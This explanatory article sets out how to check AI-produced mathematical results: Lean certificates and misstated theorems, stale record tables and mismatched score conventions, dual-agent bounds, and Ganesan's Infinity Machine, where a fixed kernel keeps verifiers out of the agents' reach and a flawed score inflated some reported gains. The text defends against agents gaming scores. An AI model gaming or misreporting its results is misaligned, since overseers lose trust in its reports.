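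For a polynomial, a checker can count the roots in an interval exactly, without a mesh. A classical method, based on Sturm's theorem, builds a list that starts with the polynomial and its derivative. Each further entry is the remainder from dividing the second-to-last entry by the last, with its sign reversed, until the remainder is a constant. The checker evaluates the list at each end of the interval and counts the sign changes along it. The difference between the two counts is the number of distinct roots in the interval, provided neither end is a root.

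| Function | Values at x = 0 | Sign changes | Values at x = 1 | Sign changes | Roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.0621, −0.5, 0.0004 | 2 | 0.5621, 1.5, 0.0004 | 0 | 2 |
| g | 0.0631, −0.5, −0.0006 | 1 | 0.5631, 1.5, −0.0006 | 1 | 0 |

Since g has no roots and is positive at 0, it is positive on the whole interval. The function f has roots at 0.23 and 0.27 and dips below zero between them.

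A function that touches zero without crossing it, such as (x − 0.25)², is the hardest case for sampling, because it leaves no margin to cover the gaps between sample points, however closely they are spaced. Exact algebra avoids this problem. A checker factors out the square, which is never negative, and counts the roots of what remains. Roeling's certificate for the sign uncertainty problem works this way.

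### When the conditions are equations

Shrinking the circles works because the conditions of a packing are inequalities, which allow small changes. Some objects have to satisfy equations exactly. For example, a spherical design of degree t is a set of points on a sphere such that every polynomial of degree up to t has the same average over the points as over the whole sphere. Georgiev and colleagues combined these requirements into one error that is zero only for a true design, and accepted any set whose error was below 10⁻⁸. On the ordinary sphere, AlphaEvolve found sets of 198, 200, 202 and 204 points for degree 19 that improved on the published list.

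A tiny error does not prove that an exact solution is nearby. For example, x² + 10⁻⁹ gets below 10⁻⁸ but is never zero. For one equation in one unknown, a change of sign is enough. Since x² − 2 is negative at 1.41 and positive at 1.42, it must be zero somewhere between them. For many equations, a checker can draw a small box around the approximate solution and use interval arithmetic to show that a step of Newton's method, a standard way to improve approximate solutions, sends every point of the box back into it. The box must then contain an exact solution. Georgiev and colleagues suggest this type of check for their designs but leave it to future work, so the new designs are very precise but unproven candidates.

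The touching cylinders raise the same issue. In two hours of computing, AlphaEvolve placed seven infinite cylinders so that the squared errors in their distances added up to about 10⁻²³. Mathematicians had already proved that seven such cylinders exist, using one to four months of processor time for each solution. AlphaEvolve's researchers believe that similar methods could turn its arrangement into a proof.

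They also had to guard against cylinders that are almost parallel. The formula for the distance between two lines divides by a number that approaches zero as the lines become parallel, which magnifies rounding errors. The verifier therefore required all the contacts to lie inside a cube with side length 100. In the search for eight cylinders, the error never fell below 0.003, which suggests that eight is impossible but doesn't prove it.

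## Checking a proof and the statement it proves

A proof that eight cylinders cannot all touch one another would have to cover every possible arrangement, including those no search has tried. Most theorems are claims of this kind, as are upper bounds on packings. A checker has no object to measure and has to follow the argument itself, and a single bad step can invalidate the proof.

Some of these arguments are very long. OpenAI's October paper on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function is 199 pages long. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person about sixteen years to read at ten seconds a line and eight hours a day.

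### What Lean checks

A Lean file contains definitions, a statement and a proof. Lean's kernel, a small program that applies a few basic rules of logic, rejects any step of the proof that doesn't follow. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so a reader can accept one from a source they wouldn't otherwise trust. A wrong sign in a calculation, which several human readers might miss, makes the check fail.

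A file can still compile without proving its theorem. The word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and Lean only gives a warning. An author can also add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. The command `native_decide` makes Lean run compiled code and accept the result, so the reader has to trust the compiler as well as the kernel. The command `#print axioms` reveals all three by listing everything a theorem assumes. For ordinary mathematics, the list should contain at most three standard entries: the axiom of choice and two technical rules about equality.

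OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 meet this standard, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Their certificates also passed Comparator, a tool that takes a trusted copy of the statement, confirms that the submitted file proves exactly that statement, and reruns the kernel.

Somebody must write the trusted copy by translating the problem from mathematical English into Lean, and the kernel can't check whether the translation is faithful. For the August results, OpenAI used the same model to find each argument and to formalize it, so a misreading of the problem could have carried over from the argument into the formalization.

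### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Suppose someone wants to prove that the radii of 26 circles in a unit square never add up to more than 2.636. This would be a major advance on the proven bound of about 2.717. The formal statement has to define a packing, and its author writes that, for all i and j,

(xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)².

The formal statement is missing "whenever i ≠ j". The condition now also compares each circle with itself, which gives 0 ≥ (2rᵢ)², so every radius must be zero. The radii add up to 0, which is less than 2.636, and the theorem follows in a few lines. Lean will accept the proof, and it is correct, but the theorem does not cover circles with positive radii.

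One way to catch this is to also ask for a formal proof that some known packing meets the definition. Here the attempt would fail at once, because no packing with a positive radius meets it.

A missing hypothesis can also produce a false counterexample. For example, one conjecture is that 16 distinct points in the plane always have a ratio of largest to smallest distance of at least 3.59. If the formal version omits the requirement that the points be distinct, two points can coincide, which makes the smallest distance zero. Lean defines any number divided by zero as zero, so the ratio is 0 and the arrangement formally refutes the conjecture. The risk is not remote, since Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in OpenAI's October release.

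Changing the order of the quantifiers "for every" and "there is" can turn an open problem into an old theorem. The October paper on the zeta function proves that there is a number c below 1 such that every zero has real part at most c, and it gives c = 7/8. Before that, nobody had proved this for any c below 1. A hurried reader could easily confuse this result with the statement that for every zero, there is a number c below 1 such that the zero's real part is at most c. Mathematicians have known since 1896 that every zero has real part below 1, so in the second statement c can be the real part of the zero itself.

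Errors of this kind happen in practice. In January 2026, months before OpenAI announced its solution, someone claimed to have a formal proof for the Navier–Stokes problem. On Lean Zulip (2026), the chat forum of Lean's users, Tomas Skrivan looked up the formal statement behind the claim and thought it was wrong. Among other things, he noted that the time T attached to a solution was a real number, and therefore finite, while the prize problem asks whether smooth solutions last forever. Proving that a solution exists only up to some time T would be a known result about short times.

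Google DeepMind researchers who worked through a database of open problems faced a related difficulty because many of the original statements were open-ended or easy to misread. In a passage that a user quoted on Lean Zulip in February, they write that an expert must still judge whether a formally verified proof addresses the intended meaning.

### The order of the checks

It makes sense to check the statement first, because it is usually the shortest part and an error there makes all further work pointless. The formal statement of the zeta result is nine lines long, while the paper is 199 pages. A number theorist who knows a little Lean can compare those nine lines with the claim in a few minutes, checking each hypothesis and the order of the quantifiers.

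The next step is to check the definitions, because a single word in a nine-line statement can depend on a long definition. This statement uses the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, which many people had used before, and Leech and colleagues conclude that there is little room for rigging. If the file had defined its own zeta function, the reader would have to check that definition and every definition beneath it line by line. The maintainers of Lean apply the same principle in their public formalization benchmark. They prefer problems that need at most about a page of new definitions. People review each problem before it is added, and Comparator then checks the solutions automatically.

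A checker then lists the axioms and runs the formal check on their own machine. Both steps are mechanical, and people outside OpenAI have repeated the check for the zeta result.

The last step is for a specialist to compare the paper with the formal statement. The paper claims the same 7/8 limit for every Dirichlet L-function, a large family of functions related to the zeta function. A specialist would check whether the nine lines of the formal statement include that claim, because the certificate covers only what those lines state. A specialist can also tell whether the field would regard the formal statement as the open problem or as an easier related one. If a paper has no certificate, the specialist also has to check the argument, which can take months.

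### Certificates, withdrawals and repairs in October

OpenAI's October release strained all of these checks at once. The quoted numbers about it seem to disagree, mostly because people are counting different things. The release contains 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, so a problem often has more than one paper. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, groups 73 papers on theoretical computer science into 40 families, and 50 on combinatorics into 37.

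On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, leaving 719. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, says that OpenAI had formalized 300 main results from those manuscripts. That is 41.7%, so the often quoted figure of 42% is a share of manuscripts. Applied to the 372 problems, 42% would mean only about 156 certificates. Readers can't convert one share into the other, because Fortnow's catalogue marks a family as formalized if the repository holds any formalization for it, even if the family has several papers.

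As of 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted three withdrawals and fourteen repairs, which is still the latest full tally. Signal Desk's figure of "more than a dozen" revisions by 8 October is consistent with that. OpenAI promised to add more formalizations as it obtained them, so the number of certificates has probably risen since. Readers can check the revision history in its repository for current figures.

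The seventeen withdrawn or repaired manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. The true share with errors is probably higher, since four days is far too short for people to read all 722 manuscripts. About 420 had no certificate, and OpenAI warns in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

All three withdrawals came from one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Other papers in the release also depend on one another. One is a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. It relies on two other new results from the release, which nobody had confirmed by 10 October. If each of the three papers had an independent 95% chance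 of being right, the chance that the full proof is sound would be only about 86%. Lean would accept a formal proof of the 62-page paper that took the other two results as hypotheses, but the theorem would still be conditional on them. This is another reason to read the hypotheses first.

Certificates do not yet remove the need for expert readers. Several mathematicians told The Verge that the Lean statements did not consistently match the papers. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said that anyone who wants to use a result without a certificate can read work that may be wrong, wait for somebody else to read it, or wait for a formalization. Models now write Lean so quickly that waiting for a formalization may be the most sensible choice for most readers, but somebody still has to check its statements against the paper.

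### Two agents and a lower bound

Without using Lean, agents have also improved bounds that need an argument about all cases. Kim and Pilanci (2026), in *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents*, studied the autocorrelation problem, which asks how low the peak density of a sum of two independent draws can be. Agents had already lowered the upper bound to 1.502862 with constructions. Kim and Pilanci raised the lower bound to 1.2937 from 1.28, where it had been since 2017.

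Their method replaces each probability distribution with a finite list of numbers, such as the share of probability in each of many small cells and the sizes of its main waves. They then write down conditions that every distribution's list must satisfy, such as the shares adding up to 1. A computer finds the lowest peak that the conditions allow. Some lists satisfy all the conditions without coming from any distribution, so the answer may be lower than the true minimum, but it can't be higher and is therefore a lower bound. Each further condition removes some of the lists that don't come from a distribution and may raise the bound.

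The proof works only if the conditions are true of every distribution. If one is wrong, it may exclude the distribution with the lowest peak, and the computer will then return a higher number that is not a valid bound, even though the calculation looks normal.

Kim and Pilanci therefore divided the work between two agents, both built on Claude Opus 4.6. The coding agent proposed a condition, wrote a proof that it always holds, and solved the new problem. The theory agent checked the proof and searched for a distribution that breaks the condition. It rejected several proposals this way. At the end, a person read the conditions and the arguments for them, and deleted those that contributed nothing. Deleting a condition is safe because it can only lower the bound, and it leaves less to check.

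A separate certificate covers the numerical part. For example, suppose we want to minimise x + y, given that 2x + y ≥ 3 and x + 2y ≥ 3. Multiplying each condition by 1/3 and adding the results gives x + y ≥ 2. Anyone given the two multipliers can confirm this bound without solving the problem. Kim and Pilanci's certificate is a much longer list of multipliers. The computed multipliers are slightly inexact, so Kim and Pilanci subtract an allowance for the error and evaluate the result in interval arithmetic.

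In the seventh version, the coding agent assumed that the distribution was symmetric about its centre and obtained a bound of 1.344. The theory agent found that the proof was valid but applied only to symmetric distributions, and that an asymmetric one might have a lower peak. Comparing the bound with known results would not have exposed the problem, because 1.344 lies between 1.28 and 1.502862. Without the theory agent's check, the result would have been recorded as a gain more than four times as large as the real one. The coding agent removed the assumption by version 14.

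In the exchange that Kim and Pilanci print, the theory agent also makes an error, describing 1.344 as below 1.28. The two agents use the same model and may miss the same errors, so the human reading matters. Kim and Pilanci acknowledge that no proof assistant has checked the conditions. A reader can run a quick independent test by checking whether the best known distributions, including lopsided ones, satisfy every condition. One failure would invalidate the bound, but finding none would not prove it.

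The agents also improved the lower bound for the Erdős minimum overlap problem, from 0.379005 to 0.37912. The problem concerns functions f with values between 0 and 1. The loop started from a program that a mathematician had published in 2022, and it added two conditions that are short enough to verify by hand. The first is that the integral of f times the squared size of any combination of waves can't be negative, because neither factor is negative. The second is the same condition for 1 − f. The 2022 program had not directly used the fact that f stays between 0 and 1 at every point.

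In both problems, the gap between the lower and upper bounds shrank by about 6%. The overlap result is easier to trust because it adds two transparent conditions to a published program. The agents built the autocorrelation program from scratch, so a checker has to examine every condition in it.

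## Checking that the old record is current and the gain is real

Kim and Pilanci's lower bound of 1.2937 is higher than the 1.28 proved in 2017, but it is a new record only if nobody proved an equal or higher bound in between. Their certificate can't show this because it contains nothing about other people's work. A checker has to look up the best earlier value, make sure it is for the same quantity, and see whether the difference is larger than the rounding in either number.

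1. Find the maintained record table, if the problem has one, and then look for anything newer in recent papers, code repositories, leaderboards and discussion threads.
2. Check that the old and new values belong to the same problem and use the same definition of the score.
3. Get the old record at full precision, with its coordinates if possible.
4. Polish the old object with ordinary software until it is as good as its arrangement allows.
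5. Score both objects with the same program and compare them.

### Tables run late

Even a well-kept table can be months out of date. Packomania's *best known packings of unequal circles with integer radii in a circle* covers circles of radius 1, 2, 3 and so on, packed into the smallest possible circle. According to its log, André Müller published his records on GitHub in December 2025, and Specht entered them on 5 July 2026. During those seven months, an agent could have beaten an entry in the table without matching Müller's packing on GitHub.

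Catalogues of open problems can be further behind. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) gives an example from quantum communication. A catalogue listed 0.259824 as the highest noise level at which a standard noisy channel provably still carries secret messages. Ganesan's AI agent reached 0.284668, an apparent gain of almost 10%. Ganesan then searched the literature and found that published work on quantum key distribution already implied about 0.2915, so the agent's noise level was not a record, although its explicit examples are new.

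The table may also change after the claim. Huang and colleagues compared all of Épi's results with the tables as of 16 September 2026, and some of those tables now include the new results. A reader who checks them today may find the agent's own value listed as the record, so the paper prints the older values next to its own.

### One object, several numbers

Packomania's table gives two numbers for each packing of unequal circles. For five circles, they are 0.5555, the radius of the largest circle when the container has radius 1, and 9.0014, the radius of the container when the smallest circle has radius 1. The largest circle has five times the radius of the smallest, so the second number is 5 divided by the first. The page's legend describes it as 1 divided by the first, which would be 1.80. A better packing raises the first number and lowers the second, so a checker who mixes them up can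 mistake a worse packing for a better one.

For 16 points in the plane, both AlphaEvolve's developers and Berthold and colleagues report the square of the distance ratio, while *ScienceFlow* reports the ratio itself.

| System | Ratio | Ratio squared |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 3.5901624 | 12.889266 |
| *ScienceFlow* | 3.5901574 | 12.889230 |

Comparing a ratio of 3.59 with its square, 12.89, would show a gain of 72%, which nobody is likely to believe. It is easier to miss that the same improvement is 0.00014% measured by the ratio and 0.00028% measured by its square.

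Two conventions can express the same value as numbers that look unrelated. Quantum researchers describe the noise in the channel above either by the probability of each of three kinds of error or by the probability that the channel replaces the signal with a random one, which is always four times as large. Ganesan's paper mentions earlier records of 0.064956 for one problem and 0.259824 for another, but these are the same noise level.

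Two versions of a problem can also share a name. AlphaEvolve mixed up signed and absolute values in the autocorrelation problem, and EinsteinArena later listed the signed version as a separate problem. Épi lowered the signed record from 1.45157 to 1.45081, and Huang and colleagues point out that the versions differ. Comparing 1.45081 with ThetaEvolve's 1.4930, which uses absolute values, would wrongly suggest an improvement of almost 3%.

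*ScienceFlow* reports a bound of 0.343293 for the sign uncertainty problem, where lower is better, and describes it as 2.5% below the strongest published bound based on Hermite polynomials. The comparison leaves out the 0.32831 that Cohn and Gonçalves had obtained with Laguerre polynomials. In one dimension, those Laguerre polynomials become Hermite polynomials after a change of variable and rescaling. For example, the second one is w²/2 − 3w/2 + 3/8, and multiplying it by 32 and setting w = z² gives 16z⁴ − 48z² + 12, which is H₄. The older bound is therefore also based on Hermite polynomials, and *ScienceFlow*'s is 4.6% worse.

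### Missing digits

Friedman's list gives only three decimals, which matters more for some entries than for others. Its 2.638 for 26 circles in a rectangle could be a rounded-down value just under 2.639, but Berthold and colleagues' 2.63930 is higher than that too.

Their result for 21 points in the plane is closer to the old record. The old squared ratio was 17.776 and theirs is 17.77499. If the old figure was rounded up, its true value could be barely above 17.775, so the gain could be anything from about 0.00001 to 0.001. The new arrangement is still better, but the table does not show by how much.

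Missing digits can also produce a false record. In the best known packing of 26 circles in a square, the radii sum to 2.635983, which a list with three decimals would cut to 2.635. AlphaEvolve's 2025 packing, with a sum of 2.635863, would then appear to beat the record by 0.0009, although it is 0.0001 worse.

When the old coordinates are available, polishing them avoids this problem. Suppose a table lists two circles of radius 0.29 in opposite corners of the unit square, with a sum of 0.58, and an agent reports 0.585 for two circles in the same corners. The apparent gain of 0.9% disappears if a checker lets the old circles grow until they touch, which raises their sum to 0.5858. Polishing keeps the arrangement and improves only the numbers, so a new object that beats the polished one usually has a different arrangement.

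Packomania follows a useful custom for credit: in January 2012, Specht improved five new packings by Tao Ye and Wenqi Huang with simple exchanges of circles, but still credited the packings to them. By the same custom, an agent that starts from a published packing and computes it to more digits would not get credit for the record, even though it improved the entry.

A harder test is to give the problem to a general solver from scratch, as Berthold and colleagues did for 32 circles. The choice of the method used for comparison can matter more than any rounding. One of Ganesan's tasks was to fit quantum programs to a chip's wiring with as few added gates as possible. On 26 programs, the agent's solution added 12,087 gates, 82% fewer than the 68,559 added by SABRE, a well-known method from 2019. On the 15 programs that later papers also report, it added 9,312 gates, 29% fewer than the best published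 total of 13,044. Only the 29% figure measures progress on the state of the art, and even that comparison favours the agent, whose program spent up to an hour on each circuit.

### The 48 multiplications of 2025

AlphaEvolve's scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices, announced in May 2025, uses 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's method. The usual method uses 64. In 1969, Strassen found that 2×2 matrices can be multiplied with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method to the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7 = 49.

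However, an algorithm with 48 multiplications had existed since 1968. Each entry of the product combines a row x of the first matrix with a column y of the second, and Shmuel Winograd rewrote this combination as

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃ + x₄y₄ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) + (x₃ + y₄)(x₄ + y₃) − x₁x₂ − x₃x₄ − y₁y₂ − y₃y₄.

Each of the 16 entries needs its own first two products on the right, which makes 32. The other products depend on only a row or only a column, so the four rows need 8 and the four columns another 8, for a total of 48.

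Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970 by using the identity

(x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) + (x₁ − y₂)(x₂ − y₁) = 2(x₁x₂ + y₁y₂).

One extra product therefore gives the whole correction for an entry, after halving. Corrections for the 7 entries in the first row and first column determine the other 9. Each of the two pairs of positions then takes 16 + 7 = 23 products, for a total of 46.

Both methods work only if the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Expanding (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) gives y₂x₂ where the answer needs x₂y₂. These are equal for numbers but usually not for blocks, which are themselves matrices. The saving on large matrices comes from applying an algorithm repeatedly to blocks, so neither method can replace Strassen's there. For a single pair of 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers, 46 multiplications were already enough, two fewer than 48.

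| Algorithm | Multiplications | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Winograd, 1968 | 48 | numbers only, not blocks |
| Strassen used twice, 1969 | 49 | none |
| Waksman, 1970 | 46 | numbers only, and needs halving |
| Smirnov, 2014 | 46 | approximate, though as accurate as desired |
| AlphaTensor, 2022 | 47 | only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0 |
| AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | 48 | complex coefficients |
| Dumas and colleagues, June 2025 | 48 | needs halving |

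AlphaTensor was an earlier DeepMind system. The arithmetic in its row is the kind that computers use on single bits.

In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to AlphaEvolve's complex coefficients because multiplying two complex numbers takes three multiplications of real numbers. For matrices of real numbers, the true number of multiplications would then be between 50 and 144, worse than Strassen's 49.

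The objection was reasonable on 2 June 2025, but it became obsolete the same month. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, found a version with only rational coefficients. They used the fact that, for any invertible matrices U, V and W,

AB = U · (U⁻¹AV)(V⁻¹BW) · W⁻¹.

Applying an algorithm to the two matrices in brackets gives another algorithm for AB with the same number of multiplications but different coefficients. Dumas and colleagues found U, V and W that remove the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's algorithm. They also did the reverse, rewriting Strassen's method with complex coefficients that it doesn't need.

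The improvement from 49 to 48 therefore holds for exact algorithms that work on blocks, in any arithmetic that allows halving. *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (2026) studies a family of such algorithms, one for each nonzero value of a parameter. It is less clear who found the improvement first, because Dumas and colleagues mention in a footnote that an earlier work had announced a similar result.

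The algorithm is also hard to find by plain numerical search. *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026) reports that none of 400 training runs from random starting points, with 48 multiplications allowed, found an exact algorithm. The minimum number of multiplications is unknown but lies between 34 and 48.

The practical gain is small. The new algorithm, applied recursively to blocks, multiplies n×n matrices in about n^2.792 steps, compared with n^2.807 for Strassen's. Davis notes that theoretical methods, which are useless in practice, reach about n^2.37.

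### The Infinity Machine

Ganesan has tried to automate the checks in this section and the previous two with the Infinity Machine, a system that one person runs from a laptop and a cloud account. In October 2026 Ganesan used it on fourteen problems in six days, for about $180 in model usage. A fixed part of the software, called the kernel, holds the verifiers and scores where the agents can't change them.

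The system also has an autonomous mode, in which a person supplies only a goal in plain words. One agent, the scout, then picks an open problem, looks up the record, and writes a verifier and a starting solution. Three checks replace a human reviewer.

- **Calibration.** The scout must supply at least four test objects whose correct outcome is known. The kernel runs the verifier on them. Valid objects must get exactly their known values, and the verifier must reject invalid ones or score them no higher than the starting solution. The scale must also extend past the record, so that beating it would register.
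- **Adversarial audit.** A fresh agent with web access checks again that the problem is open and the record current. It also tries to build invalid objects that the verifier will accept, and the kernel runs every one. If the auditor objects or any of these objects gets through, the scout has to repair the task, and it has at most three rounds to do so.
- **Blind recheck.** After the search, another agent gets the problem statement and the best solution, but never sees the verifier and has no web access. It writes its own checker, and the kernel compares the two values.

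In the first run, the scout chose a problem about error-correcting codes. The goal is to find as many 16-bit words as possible that a receiver can still tell apart after any two bits of a word are deleted. The scout found a 215-word code in a 2026 paper and took it as the record. The auditor then found codes of 216 to 223 words on EinsteinArena's public leaderboard, downloaded the largest and confirmed it with two different checkers. The verifier was sound and rejected all 18 of the auditor's invalid objects, so the task failed only because the record was outdated.

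The audit cost $1.32. Without it, the search could have rediscovered one of the public codes and reported it as a new record. The scout had read papers but not leaderboards or discussion threads, and the record on this leaderboard had risen from 216 to 223 words in five weeks. After this was fixed, six agent runs searched for a code of 224 words and found none. The blind recheck confirmed 223, and the final report listed the result as a tie.

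Two more runs ended the same way. Ganesan named a table for each, and the scout chose an entry. The second run looked for a smaller sorting network, a fixed list of comparisons that puts any input in order. For 31 inputs the record is 180 comparisons. The best attempt used 179 but failed on one input pattern out of about two billion. The third run looked for a larger code with four binary and five ternary positions, where the record was 186 words. The best attempt had 189 words, but two of them were too similar. During this run, literature websites blocked the agents for sending too many requests, so the scout and the auditor relied on the record table alone. The system's report states this. The three runs cost $27.42 in total.

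The second run also had an error that passed all the checks. Fewer comparisons are better, so the scout set a scale from 186 to 175, expecting 175 to score 1. The kernel instead gave a score of 1 to the first number, 186. The record of 180 therefore scored 0.455, and a record-breaking 179 would have scored only 0.364. Because the recheck and the report use only the highest-scoring solution, a network with 179 comparisons would have stayed in the archive unreported.

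Calibration had confirmed the test objects' values but not whether better objects scored higher. The auditor assumed they did and reported the record as 0.545. The agent that wrote the report noticed that 0.545 and 0.455 disagreed but did not work out why. Ganesan had made the same mistake on a chip-design task and caught it before any agent started. He recommends an easy check that the better of two known objects gets the better score.

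All the system's new results came from campaigns in which Ganesan, using an AI coding assistant, did much of the work. Ganesan chose each problem, checked it against the literature, and wrote the verifier, the starting solution and the notes for the agents. After each session Ganesan added what the agents had tried to the notes, and at the end certified the results. One problem asks how few simple quantum states can be combined to give seven copies of a particular state. The first session on it found nothing. Ganesan then rewrote the list of strategies that the system assigns to its agents, and the next session lowered the best known number from 12 to 10 by following a direction that the notes listed as untried.

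The comparison was unusually careful for at least one of these results. An agent raised the noise level at which a standard quantum channel provably still works from 0.064956 to 0.064966. Ganesan tested the new state with the unmodified exact checking program written by the holders of the old record. The gain is tiny, but the same program produced both values.

### A floor for gains

Huang and colleagues decide before a search how large an improvement must be to count. For each problem they fix what they call a ruler, which consists of the validity rules, the score, its normalization and the old value. They check that their program reproduces the old record. They also set a gain floor δ, a positive number. If b is the old value and f(x) the score of a new object x, and lower scores are better, Épi accepts x only when it is valid and

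b − f(x) ≥ δ.

The floor determines whether a valid object is enough of an improvement to report, whereas a tolerance helps determine whether the object is valid. Without a floor, extra digits or routine clean-up of the old object would count as progress. Huang and colleagues base the floor on the score's smallest possible change and on how much known clean-up methods can improve the score. If the score is a whole-number count, such as the number of words in a code, the floor can be 1.

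For 26 circles, *ScienceFlow* lists the scores of four systems as 2.6359828390, 2.6359830395, 2.6359830774 and 2.6359830849. Each score is higher than the one before. If a gain must be at least one millionth to count, all four systems tie, because the highest and lowest scores differ by only about a quarter of that.

The floor, the smallest gain that counts as an improvement, has to match the form of the score. *ScienceFlow* improved on AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 16 points by 0.000005 in the ratio, or 0.000036 in its square. A floor of 0.00001 would reject the gain in the ratio but accept the gain in its square, although both compare the same two arrangements. Huang and colleagues therefore fix the normalization and the floor together. Fixing them before the search also stops people from choosing a floor just below the gain they got.

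### What 120 records amount to

Épi set 120 records by these rules: 97 packings, 20 numerical bounds, and one result each on a delivery-route problem, the signed autocorrelation problem and a problem in number theory. Huang and colleagues count only the final result for each problem size, so a string of small improvements to one packing counts once, but different sizes count separately. For example, five coefficients in one table about sets of whole numbers count as five records, and four dimensions of the Cohn–Elkies lower bounds count as four. The 120 records fall into 20 families of problems.

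The total number of records depends heavily on how the tables are organised. A packing table has a separate entry for each number of circles, and a program that beats one neglected entry will often beat neighbouring entries too. A problem with a single unknown constant can add only one record, however hard it is.

Records also differ enormously in size. Épi shrank the triangle needed to hold 34 pentagons by 0.0445%, shortened a delivery plan from 380,107 to 380,092 (0.004%), and narrowed the range known to contain a constant from chaos theory by a factor of more than 3.6 million. Each counts as one record. Épi also proved a new case of Tuza's conjecture, which concerns how many edges one must delete from a network to remove all its triangles, but Huang and colleagues list theorems separately, so the proof does not count as a record.

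As with OpenAI's releases, a count of successes means little without the number of attempts. Davis complained in 2025 that Google DeepMind had published the statements of only the 13 problems on which AlphaEvolve beat the record, leaving out more than 37 others. The company said it wanted "to avoid clutter". Ganesan's paper lists every problem, including those where nothing improved. It also classifies all 104 agent runs in the fourteen campaigns. The agent improved on its starting solution in 39 runs, but eight of those gains came wholly or partly from a flawed score that Ganesan later fixed.

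A count like Épi's shows that an agent can produce valid improvements across many problems in a few days, which is useful to anyone who maintains a table of records. It can also measure progress if successive agents work on the same frozen list with the same floors. To judge how hard the records were to beat, readers need the age of each old value, the relative gain and the result of an ordinary solver.

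## Checking whether the result was already known

A record table lists values, so beating every entry does not show that the object or argument behind the new value is new. The check for a construction starts by comparing the object with known ones.

### Known objects in new coordinates

Two agents can find the same kissing arrangement but report coordinates with no number in common, because rotating the arrangement changes its coordinates. The order of the vectors is also arbitrary. Rotation does not change the inner products between vectors, and sorting these removes the effect of the order, so the sorted lists of inner products are a good first thing to compare.

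The two classical ways to fit 12 spheres around a central one show why the whole list matters. Both have six spheres around the equator of the central one, each touching its two neighbours, and three more resting in alternate hollows above them. The last three go below, in one of two positions. If they sit directly beneath the upper three, the arrangement is hexagonal. If they are turned by 60 degrees, it is cubic, as in a pyramid of oranges.

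Both arrangements have 24 touching pairs, and in both every outer sphere touches exactly four others, so a program can't distinguish them by counting contacts, either in total or per sphere. It can distinguish them by comparing their full lists of 66 inner products, which differ.

| Inner product | Pairs, hexagonal | Pairs, cubic |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (touching) | 24 | 24 |
| 0 | 12 | 12 |
| −1/3 | 3 | 0 |
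| −1/2 | 18 | 24 |
| −5/6 | 6 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 6 |

The difference comes from the nine pairs that consist of an upper and a lower sphere. As unit vectors, the upper three have height √(2/3) and lie 1/√3 from the vertical axis, and the lower three are the same distance below the equator. If the horizontal directions of two such spheres differ by an angle θ, their inner product is

(cos θ)/3 − 2/3.

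In the hexagonal arrangement, θ is 0 or 120 degrees, which gives −1/3 or −5/6. In the cubic one, θ is 60 or 180 degrees, which gives −1/2 or −1. An arrangement whose list contains −1/3 therefore cannot be the cubic one in other coordinates. The number 12 is even less useful for identifying the arrangement, because 12 spheres also fit at the corners of an icosahedron, with no two of them touching.

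Two sets of points with different lists of distances must be different, but sets with the same list can also differ. Take the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (4, 0), and add either (3, 1), which makes a trapezoid, or (1, −1), which makes a kite. Both shapes have the six distances √2, √2, 2, √10, √10 and 4. To tell them apart, a checker looks for a way to pair the points of one shape with the points of the other so that every distance matches. Comparing the distances from each point narrows the search. In the kite, the distances from (0, 0) are √2, √2 and 4. No corner of the trapezoid has those three distances, so no pairing works.

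A program can treat hundreds of vectors the same way. It pairs only vectors whose lists of inner products agree, extends the matching one vector at a time, and backtracks when corresponding entries in the two tables of inner products differ. A complete match guarantees that a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, carries one arrangement onto the other. If the coordinates are rounded, the program also needs a tolerance for treating nearly equal numbers as equal. Two multi-agent systems have produced arrangements of 604 vectors in dimension 11, and it would take a comparison like this to show whether the arrangements are the same.

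### AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional Kakeya set

Other problems also have equivalent solutions that look different. Rotating or reflecting a circle packing in a square gives up to eight versions of the same packing. A change of coordinates can turn one matrix-multiplication algorithm into another, like the change that removed the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and shifting it or applying an invertible linear map gives another Kakeya set of the same size, because these changes map lines to lines.

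A small example in the plane shows how well this can hide a match. The arithmetic is that of remainders after division by an odd prime p, so the plane has p² points. For each slope m, take the line y = mx − m². A point (x, y) lies on one of these lines exactly when the equation m² − xm + y = 0 has a solution m, which happens when

x² − 4y is a square.

Adding a vertical line completes the Kakeya set. Now suppose an agent chooses the lines y = mx + m² + 5m instead. Its condition is that

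(x + 5)² + 4y is a square.

The two conditions give the same construction, because replacing x by x + 5 and y by −y in the first gives the second. This is easy to miss, since for p = 101 they select different points, and programs that generate the two sets would not look alike. If nobody spots the substitution, a computer can count how many points of each set lie on each line of the plane. The sorted list of these counts does not change under any such substitution, so if the two lists differ, the sets do not match.

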